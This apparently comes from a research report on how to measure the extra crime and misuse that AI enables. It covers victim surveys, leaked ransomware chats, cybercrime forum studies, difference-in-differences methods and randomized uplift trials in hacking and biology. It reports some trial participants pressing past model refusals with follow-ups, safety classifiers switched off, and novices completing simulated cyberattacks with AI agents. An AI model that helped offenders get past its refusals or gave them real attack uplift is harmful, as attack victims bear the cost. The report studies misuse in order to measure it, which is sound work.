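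Rare crimes are also hard to measure with surveys. Suppose a new kind of deepfake scam has 4,900 victims a year among the roughly 49 million people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. A survey of 30,000 people would include three victims on average, with a 5% chance of including none. For this reason the Office for National Statistics prefers police figures for robbery, even though robbery is more common than this hypothetical scam.

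Adding a question about AI wouldn't help much, because most victims have no evidence of whether the offender used it. In *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics reports that victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of fraud incidents in the year to March 2025, and in 90% of bank and credit account fraud. Someone who finds an unfamiliar payment on a bank statement can't tell whether the thief used a language model. In 13% of virus incidents, victims didn't know how the virus had reached their device. In 28% of hacking incidents, the offenders took the victim's details from an organisation's customer database, so the victim saw nothing of the attack.

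Where there was contact, the victim may have heard a cloned voice or read a message from a model without recognising it as AI. Victims may also suspect AI when none was used. If they did so in 3% of 4.5 million incidents, the survey would wrongly count 135,000 incidents as AI fraud. Complaints also depend on victims' suspicions. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) puts the FBI's total for AI-related fraud in 2025 at more than 22,000 complaints, but that total includes only people who both suspected AI and came forward.

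Not knowing which cases involved AI is less of a problem for estimating the uplift ratio, U, than it seems, because U depends on the total amount of harmful activity. A survey can provide a total that is largely unaffected by changes in reporting, although it counts incidents instead of campaigns.

### Records from the offenders' side

Seized servers, leaked chats and interviews can reveal failed campaigns and successes that no victim reported. They don't meet the standard of the other designs, because they cover groups that the police caught, a rival exposed or a member left, rather than a random sample. But a complete record from one group covers all of its campaigns, including any that nobody else detected.

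In practice the record is rarely complete. In May 2026 someone offered to sell internal data from The Gentlemen, a group that supplies ransomware to other criminals for a share of the ransom. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) draws on about 44 megabytes of the roughly 16 gigabytes. The seller had posted that portion as proof, and so had a reason to pick interesting parts. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) counts 3,366 messages and 66 confirmed victims in the leaked chats.

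The members' comments on AI are fairly sober. According to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), the administrator said he had built a control panel in three days by describing what he wanted to a model, but stressed that someone still had to understand its output and correct it by hand. Another member suggested using a model to search hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, which shows interest but not that anyone did it. The chats reveal more about how the group judged these tools than a ban report could. They don't show how long the panel would have taken without AI, or whether it led to any additional attacks.

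Leaks can also help measure p for other records. Ransomware groups publish victims' names to pressure them into paying, and analysts often count attacks from these lists. Check Point Research found 412 victims on The Gentlemen's site but thinks those who paid are probably missing. One leaked negotiation ended with a payment of $190,000. To use invented figures, if the full chats named 60 victims and 45 of them were on the site, p for the site would be 0.75, and the 412 names would imply about 550 victims.

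Forums provide much larger samples. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a collection of posts from cybercrime forums, found 97,895 threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, and read 3,203 closely. They found little sign that AI helped beginners become capable hackers. Beginners mostly still relied on ready-made scripts, while people with some skill used AI to save time on ordinary programming. AI made more difference in activities that were already heavily automated, such as running social media bots and filling websites with spam, and in some romance scams. When the researchers extended the data to July 2026, they saw coding with Claude become common from January, but still mainly for routine programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results.

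The study also shows how non-random sampling can mislead. Of the 3,203 threads, 300 were sampled randomly across time and forums, and 300 randomly across topics. A language model selected the other 2,603 after the researchers told it to look for AI-assisted coding and hacking. About 80% of these were relevant, but Hughes and colleagues found that the model's selections alone gave a "wholly misleading" picture because they were mostly about coding and left out far more common uses. A developer that searches its logs only for the misuse it expects could be misled in the same way.

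However, the random samples are small. By the rule of three, something absent from 300 random threads could still occur in 1% of all threads, or nearly 1,000 threads here. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions, so the team is less likely to have missed a common use of AI, but could still have missed a rare one. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, a trade in tools and guides would have appeared on the forums. This inference is reasonable for the open forums they studied but weaker for closed groups, and they acknowledge that people who use AI effectively may have little incentive to post about it.

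How often criminals talk about AI is a poor measure of how often they use it. Sundriyal and colleagues searched 373,024 posts and comments from 2018 to January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. Only 1,102, or 0.30%, mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The community about attacking banks had three mentions and the one about money laundering had five. The researchers conclude that AI "saturates" the communities that share knowledge and leaves the later stages of fraud largely untouched, but neither conclusion follows from the counts. Even in the hacking community, only about 1% of the content mentioned AI, and a fraudster who has ChatGPT polish every message has no need to discuss it on a forum.

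Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of whom traffickers had forced to work there. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to improve their wording, translate and draft replies. If the 34 were a random sample of all such workers, we could be 95% confident that at least 92% of workers used ChatGPT daily. But the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, and colleagues from the same compound would probably give the same answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the 34 came from only five compounds, each with its own rule about ChatGPT. They would then be closer to five observations than to 34, and the lower limit would be 55% even if the compounds were a random sample.

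Interviewers can also ask how people worked before they had AI and what they would do without it, which no audit or survey of victims can establish. The answers depend on memory and guesswork, but they concern the denominator of U. Insiders in this study said cost was the main barrier to replacing workers with AI, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. None reported a scam run entirely by AI. The compounds could therefore probably have kept operating without ChatGPT, though perhaps in fewer languages and with fewer victims.

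## Comparing attack rates across changes in AI access

Insiders can only guess how they would work without AI, but researchers can sometimes compare attack rates before and after an event that gives people access to a model or takes it away. Few researchers have done this for crime or propaganda, and none has yet produced a convincing estimate of the uplift ratio, U.

### Why before and after is not enough

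The closest attempt concerns the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, analysed 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses from January 2022 to October 2023, and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from January 2021 to October 2023. Both sets come from websites where people report abuse. Luu and Samuel fitted a line to the weekly counts that could jump and change slope on the release date:

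weekly reports = b₀ + b₁ × week + b₂ × released + b₃ × weeks since release

Here "released" is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, so b₂ is the size of the jump and b₃ is the change in slope. Weekly reports of malicious addresses jumped by 1.12 million, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 1.61 million. The earlier trend had reached about 4.6 million a week by then, so this is a rise of 24%. Weekly scam reports jumped by 722, or about 76%.

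Other events could have caused these jumps. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks before the release, which could have prompted both new scams and more complaints. The websites may also have gained users. When Luu and Samuel used a different model that controlled for the price of Bitcoin, the jump in scam reports was still 700, but the interval ran from 58 to 1,342. They advise caution about causes and say a comparison series would help rule out other explanations.

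The timing also makes it doubtful that AI explains the jump in malicious addresses. Criminals would have had to start attacking from about a quarter more addresses almost immediately, before most of them could have learned to use ChatGPT. The gap then narrowed by about 16,700 reports every week. Luu and Samuel call this decrease trivial compared with the jump, but over the remaining 47 weeks it adds up to about 780,000 reports, or 70% of the jump. However, the narrowing was not statistically significant.

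### Adding a comparison group

Attacks that AI does not affect can show how much would have changed anyway. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same time in a group that was not affected. In an invented example, recorded attacks that AI can help with rise from 100 to 180 a year after a model's release, while comparable attacks that it can't help with rise from 100 to 120. If the AI-suited attacks would also have grown by 20% without the model, there would have been 120 of them instead of 180, and the ratio is

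(180/100) / (120/100) = 1.5

A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 1.8.

The method assumes parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) sets out the standard form, in which the averages of the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Because we compare ratios here, the two groups would instead have to grow by the same percentage. Suppose the comparison attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,200, while AI-suited attacks rise from 100 to 180. Equal percentages predict 120 AI-suited attacks without the model, but equal amounts predict 300, so the model would appear to increase attacks under the first assumption and reduce them under the second. Researchers should therefore choose and justify one version before they see the result. The method also assumes that nobody changed their behaviour in advance because they expected the event.

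Criminals can also distort the comparison by switching from one type of attack to the other. Suppose both types would have risen to 120 without AI, and AI leads criminals to replace 30 comparison attacks with 30 AI-suited ones. There are then 150 AI-suited attacks and 90 comparison attacks, and the method gives a ratio of 1.67. But the total is 240 with or without AI, so U for all attacks together is 1.

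### When detection changes too

Now suppose that the detection probability, p, fell from 0.6 to 0.4 for the AI-suited attacks and did not change for the others. Then the 100 AI-suited attacks recorded before the change in access represent about 167 actual attacks, and the 180 recorded after it represent 450, a 2.7-fold rise. The comparison attacks still rose 1.2-fold, so the corrected ratio is 2.7/1.2, or 2.25. If p had instead risen from 0.4 to 0.6, the actual numbers would be 250 and 300, and the corrected ratio would be 1.

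The method therefore needs parallel trends in detection as well as in attacks. Changes in p that both groups share cancel out, so the ratio stays correct if, for example, a new website raises reporting equally for both types of attack. But if AI makes campaigns shorter and so harder to notice, p falls only for the attacks that AI helps with, and the change in AI access itself violates the assumption.

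Criminologists have the same problem with police figures, as Brame, Turner and Paternoster (2012) explain in *Surveying Residential Burglaries*. A national survey found that Americans reported 59% of burglaries to the police in 2010 and 52% in 2011. Between those years, police-recorded residential burglaries in Charlotte, North Carolina, fell by 13%, from 7,305 to 6,352. If reporting in Charlotte followed the national rate, the true number fell by less than 2%. In nearby Durham, the recorded number rose by 10%. Comparing the two cities to judge a new policing policy would mean assuming that reporting had changed equally in both, which a national survey can't confirm.

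### Where access to AI changes

| Change in access | What to compare | Time window | How switching weakens the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model | Attacks that the model helps with and attacks that it doesn't | Several months, since criminals need time to adopt it | Criminals who already had a similar model gain little |
| A country blocks a model | Activity of criminals based there and in neighbouring countries | A few weeks around the start and end of the block | Criminals use other models or disguise their location |
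| A service goes down | Scam messages sent during the outage and in the same hours of other weeks | Hours, plus the next day to catch postponed work | Software can switch to another model within seconds |
| A developer adds a safeguard | Crimes that it should hinder and crimes that it leaves alone | A few weeks | Criminals move to an older or open-weight model |
| A developer bans an actor | The actor's later attacks and those of similar actors not yet banned | Weeks to months | The actor opens a new account or changes developer |

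To estimate the effect of safeguards and bans, researchers have to measure attacks outside the developer's own service, because misuse on that service will fall even if every attacker switches to another model.

If criminals switch to other models when one goes offline, comparing attack rates with and without that model can miss most of AI's effect. Suppose AI raises the number of attacks from 100 to 200 a week, so U is 2. One model then goes offline, and criminals use other models to carry out 80% of the additional attacks. The total falls only to 180, so the ratio of attacks with the model to attacks without it is 200/180, or 1.11. This ratio measures what the one model adds while the others remain available, not the effect of AI as a whole.

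A release is useful for this comparison only if criminals respond to it at a known time. In the dark-web communities that Sundriyal and colleagues studied, content about AI was about 20 times as frequent per month after ChatGPT's release as before, with 92.5% of it appearing in the last 38% of the timeline. Later releases had less consistent effects. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of AI image generation on cybercrime forums stayed fairly steady even as new models came out. Both studies measured discussion, so they don't show when attacks changed.

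Economists studying lawful work have made fuller use of ChatGPT's release. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) describes comparisons between freelance jobs with high and low exposure to AI, and between the programming site Stack Overflow and similar platforms. Researchers could similarly rank types of attack by their exposure to AI.

In the best-known regional restriction, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned about four weeks later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely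 to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a sizeable but short-lived fall in output, which it linked to Italians looking for ways around the block.

Italy's block on ChatGPT was a weak test of life without AI because the rival chatbots Claude and Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative signs that Italians turned to tools that hide a user's location. Two analyses of the block reached quite different results about public code, which is far easier to observe than crime. *Beyond Code* (2025) also studies what happened when Italy lifted the block, which is a useful check because regaining access should reverse any real effect of losing it.

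There seems to be no equivalent study of Italian criminals, and one would be hard to do because researchers would need to know where the attackers were. Fraud against Italians would be the wrong outcome to measure, because many people who defraud Italians live elsewhere and kept their access. Countries where ChatGPT isn't officially available, such as Russia and Iran, aren't a clean comparison either, because OpenAI has found and banned Russian and Iranian operators who were using it anyway.

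Safeguards are promising for before-and-after comparisons because the developer knows exactly when they took effect, but measurement has to start beforehand. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected a roughly random sample of public conversations with Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. They estimate that 2.94% to 3.05% of the conversations in which Grok made an image produced sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Their data begin on 19 February 2026, after X had restricted the image feature in January, so they can't show whether the restrictions reduced the abuse. Even with earlier data, a fall on X could have meant that users had moved to websites that specialise in such images.

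Researchers can also follow a single campaign as it adopts AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the period before the change. In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the copied ones.

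Wack and colleagues had no comparison site, and they acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation. The operators chose when to adopt AI, perhaps because they had already decided to expand. Copying an article takes little work, so it isn't obvious that writing had limited their output, although they also used AI to select articles. Even if AI caused the whole increase, U would not change, because it counts campaigns rather than articles.

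### Checks on the comparison

One safeguard is to look at outcomes that the event should not affect, as a study of cybercrime without AI illustrates. In December 2022 police seized 49 domains belonging to services that flood websites with traffic for a fee, which took about half of these services offline. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) examined several independent records of such attacks and found that the global number fell by 20% to 40%. The effect was statistically significant only for attacks that use UDP, a protocol these services typically rely on. If the fall had come from a general change in record-keeping, other attacks should have fallen as well.

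The effect of the first seizures lasted about six weeks at most. More than half of the seized sites returned, with a median delay of one day, and a second round of seizures in May 2023 had little impact. If criminals replace a lost AI model as quickly, a study that averages over a year will miss most of the effect of losing it. The first seizures also came two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison around that date would mix the effects of the two events. The seizures would probably have lowered Luu and Samuel's counts.

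Finding attacks that AI doesn't affect is difficult, because models can help with writing, programming and research. One candidate is old malware that still spreads by itself years after its developers stopped working on it. If reports of such malware also rise after a model's release, people are probably detecting or reporting more attacks in general.

Researchers can also repeat the comparison on earlier dates, when nothing relevant happened. If the comparison is sound, the two groups should change by similar amounts. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) compares Virginia, which in 1989 made it easier to carry concealed guns, with neighbouring Maryland. Before the law, murder rates in the two states moved similarly enough to make Maryland a plausible comparison for murder, but assault rates did not.

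Passing this check doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel. *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) instead uses differences between the earlier trends to set a range for the answer. For instance, if growth in the two types of attack had differed by up to 10% in earlier years, the ratio of 1.5 would become a range from 1.36 to 1.65.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines deepfake posting around two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing deepfake pornography, and a week later MrDeepfakes, the largest website dedicated to it, closed. The study compares deepfake sections of three other websites with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend before the events. After the events,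 one of the three, which the paper calls Website A, received 737 more deepfake posts a week than its synthetic control.

To judge whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for every other section as if the events had targeted it. The deepfake section's divergence was the most extreme of 27, so the probability of such a rank by chance (the p-value) is 1/27, or 0.037. Requests also rose more than expected on the message board 4chan, but with only ten sections to rank, the p-value could not be lower than 0.1, however large the effect.

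Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that deepfake activity moved between websites instead of shrinking. But the extra posts on Website A began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to a British online safety deadline on 16 March. Better image generators could also explain the timing, since they would increase deepfakes without increasing ordinary pornography. In that case, some of the extra posts would be uplift from AI.

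Changes in detection matter less for outcomes that are hard to hide. Ransom payments in Bitcoin, such as those to DeadBolt, remain on a public ledger, and stolen data that criminals publish is also hard to conceal. However, payments can fall even as attacks increase if more victims refuse to pay, and criminals sometimes repackage old leaks as new ones.

A short time window helps too, because companies rarely rebuild their detection systems within a few days. Short windows work better for outages and sudden blocks than for releases, since most criminals won't have learned to use a new model within a week.

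### Bounds for unreported attacks

Usually nobody knows how much detection changed. Researchers can still report every ratio compatible with a stated limit on unreported attacks. In the invented example, suppose that up to 10% of attacks could be missing from each of the four counts. The true ratio is lowest if the missing attacks are all among the earlier AI-suited attacks and the later comparison attacks, which gives 1.5 × 0.9², or 1.22. It is highest in the opposite case, at 1.5/0.9², or 1.85. The range widens quickly as the possible share of unreported attacks grows:

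| Largest share that could be unreported in any count | Range for the true ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.22 to 1.85 |
| 20% | 0.96 to 2.34 |
| 30% | 0.74 to 3.06 |
| 50% | 0.38 to 6.00 |

If more than about 18% of attacks could be missing from any count, the range includes 1, and the data no longer show that AI increased attacks. If 92% could be missing, as police figures for fraud in England and Wales suggest, the range would run from about 0.01 to more than 200.

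A limit on how much detection changed is more useful than a limit on how many attacks are missing. Suppose the observed ratio is 1.5. If researchers can show that the detection rate for one type of attack relative to the other changed by a factor of at most 1.2, the true ratio lies between 1.25 and 1.8, however many attacks are missing. Test cases planted before and after the change in AI access could support such a limit.

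Missing cases can matter even in a good sample. Fontana and colleagues could not analyse 1,436 of their 51,477 image conversations because the pictures were no longer available, perhaps deleted by users or X. The share of abusive conversations is about 2.9% if none of those 1,436 were abusive and 5.8% if all of them were.

*Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (Gutknecht and Liu, 2024) derives bounds for a method related to difference-in-differences when people conceal what they do, and applies them to cannabis use among American schoolchildren. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes difference-in-differences and bounds for incidents in which AI systems fail, but leaves the estimates to future work.

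### E-values and what they leave out

A hidden common cause is another possible source of error. Suppose researchers find that attack rates are 1.5 times as high in countries where a model is available. Wealth could explain this, since rich countries may get new models sooner and have more money to steal. The E-value is the smallest strength of association that such a hidden factor would need with both access and attacks to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula

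E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37

Wealth would thus have to be associated with both the model's availability and the attack rate, each by a factor of at least 2.37. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. For example, a factor of 1.71 for one would be enough if the factor for the other were 5.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also giving the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. In the invented example of 180 and 120 attacks, the ratio has a 95% interval of about 1.05 to 2.15, accounting only for chance and assuming attacks are independent. The E-value for 1.05 is only about 1.3. The paper also recommends naming plausible hidden factors and comparing the E-value with the known effects of similar factors.

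In comparisons over time, the E-value can make a result look more robust to confounding than it is. Suppose a new payment app launches on the same day as a model and makes only AI-suited attacks more profitable. Because the launches coincide, the association between the app and the model's availability is as strong as it can be. The app would then have to raise those attacks only 1.5-fold, rather than 2.37-fold (the E-value), to explain the whole result.

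The E-value also doesn't cover selection into the record. It concerns factors that influence AI access and attacks, not those that determine which attacks anyone records. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, show that selection generally requires four numbers. Two describe how strongly a hidden factor is related to the outcome, with one number for people who have the exposure (here, AI access) and one for people who don't. The other two describe how strongly the factor is related to selection in the same groups. If all four are equal, each has to be at least

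√RR + √(RR − √RR)

which is about 1.75 for a ratio of 1.5. Someone who used 2.37 as the threshold for selection would therefore overestimate how robust the result is. The ordinary E-value formula applies to selection only under further assumptions, for example that selection goes with a higher risk of attack both with and without AI access, or that the conclusion is meant only for the recorded population.

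Even the version with four numbers doesn't fit most records of misuse. It assumes that, among targets with the same AI access and the same hidden factor, those in the record are no more likely to have been attacked than those outside it. A database that lists only attacks violates this assumption. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the E-value to cover hidden causes, selection and misclassification together, where misclassification would include counting an undetected attack as no attack. If detection is the only concern, a simpler calculation is enough. A 50% rise in p for AI-suited attacks, relative to p for the comparison attacks, would fully explain the ratio of 1.5.

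## Combining controlled experiments with field data

To compare attack rates, researchers need to know how detection changed, and they rarely do. A randomised uplift trial avoids this problem. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose who gets AI, and give everyone the same proxy task, a safe stand-in for a harmful one. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and everything else, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the AI. The researchers also see every attempt and count someone who gives up after an hour as a failure, so the detection probability, p, is 1 in both groups.

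Without random assignment, a comparison can mislead even if every attempt is visible. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams in a 72-hour competition. But the teams chose how to enter, and those that chose AI may already have been better hackers.

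### Hacking trials

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and more technical people. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps.

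AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed an attack. On the easiest attack, the share who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. With about 78 people in each group, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two success rates near 50% is about 16 points, and it is wider for novices alone. The true effect on novices could therefore be negligible or very large. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so the study could have detected only an enormous effect on those.

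Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference was not significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished, which brings back the selection bias that random assignment had removed. If AI helped some slower novices finish at all, their times would make the AI group look slower and hide part of the benefit.

Newer models have made these results outdated as a guide to what AI can do. A month after the trial's publication, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reported that Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, had solved every challenge, each in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

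This second test had no control group, but the people who worked without AI in the original trial provide a rough baseline for the same challenges. The change from almost no successes to complete success is too large for differences in procedure to explain. The result still doesn't show how many real attacks would succeed, because nobody was defending the simulated systems.

### Biology trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the other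 76 (6.6%). The ratio of these completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The finding of "no significant uplift" leaves open whether AI helped, because the interval includes both a fall in success of about three quarters and a rise to more than double. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. But so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

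In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks in the trial. The pooled analysis suggests that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related.

Even so, the benefit was small compared with what the models could do in written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices also gained much more from AI in an entirely computer-based trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio (95% interval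 2.63 to 6.87).

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) used the participants' conversations and notebooks to offer another, which is that some participants took approaches that couldn't have worked. In one task, 12 people with AI succeeded. The original data suggested that 56 had chosen suitable materials, which would put their success rate in the practical work at 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the rate was up to 41%. Many of the others had received wrong advice. The 29 may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others would probably have had a success rate below 41% even with the right approach.

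Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. Recent tests of written plans also suggest this, but they are small. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol. Twelve who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, significantly fewer than a control group of six with only the internet. Ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. An earlier group with the older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than the Opus 4.6 group, averaging 5.6, which shows how much results from such small groups can vary, although the earlier group also had an extra day.

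In June, Anthropic reported a harmless planning exercise in plant biology with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. Two of three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams of specialists. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams had been equally good, general biologists would have taken the top two places one time in five. Because every team had AI, Anthropic couldn't measure how much the model added by comparing teams. It relied on graders, who estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI instead of 16 hours.

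### From volunteers to offenders

Volunteers differ from offenders, which could bias a trial's result in either direction. Most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were undergraduates, and all were paid hourly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that recruiting a truly representative group for such a study is "probably impossible". A determined offender might persist for months and learn to use the models well, which would make the trial's estimate too low. But such a person might also succeed without AI, for example by hiring someone, which would make the estimate too high.

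Researchers can simulate a motive, but participants still have nothing to gain or lose from the crime. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave non-experts an attacker's life story and motives and asked them to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had a model from the start, another never had one, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. The study, which Amazon conducted before releasing a model, confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks.

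Safeguards also differ between trials. Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety classifiers. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, the models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models' help and refusals. Someone using an open-weight model without safeguards would avoid the refusals but might get weaker help.

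Trial participants are also given AI, whereas offenders decide whether to use it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that risk assessments should therefore cover adoption and impact as well as capability. Adoption depends on whether a tool cuts costs, reaches more targets, is easy to use and gets past defences. Impact depends on who adopts the tool and whether it enables new kinds of attack or brings in new attackers.

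Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate this with phishing. Models write convincing emails cheaply, yet the FBI did not record a notable increase in phishing complaints in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's count fell suddenly after March 2023, and the group attributed the fall to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. The fall after Freenom's closure is better evidence for this than the flat complaints, because complaints can stay level if attacks rise while detection falls.

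Lukošiūtė and Swanda also described adoption as low, which is now out of date. Since late 2024, researchers had asked 34 workers from romance-baiting compounds about AI, and all 34 used ChatGPT daily. But the distinction between adoption and impact still matters, because a worker who uses a chatbot every day to polish messages may not defraud more people as a result.

Vaccaro and colleagues focus on improving the trials themselves. To measure harmful capability uplift, they propose comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-only condition shows whether people add anything to the model's answer. In Anthropic's protocol trial, five runs of Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the average for biologists who used it, so the biologists apparently added little.

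Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. That threshold may suit rare catastrophes, but a trial sized for it could miss a 40% increase in fraud, which would harm many people. For proxy tasks, they want evidence that results on one task predict results on similar ones, for instance by explaining more than 25% of the variation. A proxy that only just passed would leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody could ethically check it against the real crime.

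Because large trials take months, the proposal would use a regression to predict new models' uplift from their benchmark scores. A regression based on computer tasks would probably have predicted far more uplift in the biology laboratory than Hong and colleagues found, so researchers would need to fit the regression to trials that resemble the activity they want to predict.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts how a trial result would affect real-world risk. If a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The group therefore expected a fivefold effect in the trial to slightly more than double the real-world risk. The smaller real-world effect is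 plausible because the outbreaks counted included those caused by laboratory accidents, which don't depend on what novices can do. But these estimates are still judgements, and the same group's median forecast for success with AI in the original trial was 27%, about five times the actual figure.

### Quantitative risk models

Risk models divide the step from trial to world into smaller ones and attach a number to each. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine attack scenarios, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each scenario combines four factors:

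expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Two of these factors determine volume uplift, the increase in the number of attacks that people can launch:

volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) / (actors × attempts per actor, without AI)

In an invented example, 50 groups each make ten attempts a year without AI. Each attempt has a 4% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $20 million. With AI, 60 groups make 15 attempts each, the chance of success is 5%, and the damage per success is $1.2 million. Attempts rise from 500 to 900, a volume uplift of 1.8, while expected damage rises 2.7-fold to $54 million. If each attempt is a separate campaign, volume uplift is the part of the model closest to the uplift ratio, U.

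Murray and colleagues based the model's inputs for the world without AI on threat intelligence and past cases, and an expert reviewed the figures for each scenario. These sources contain mostly detected attacks, so the baseline can underrepresent undetected ones.

The estimates of AI's effect on each factor come from expert judgement. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and revised their figures. They judged how each factor would change if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Language models playing the part of experts also produced estimates for many scenarios, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution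 of possible damage for each scenario.

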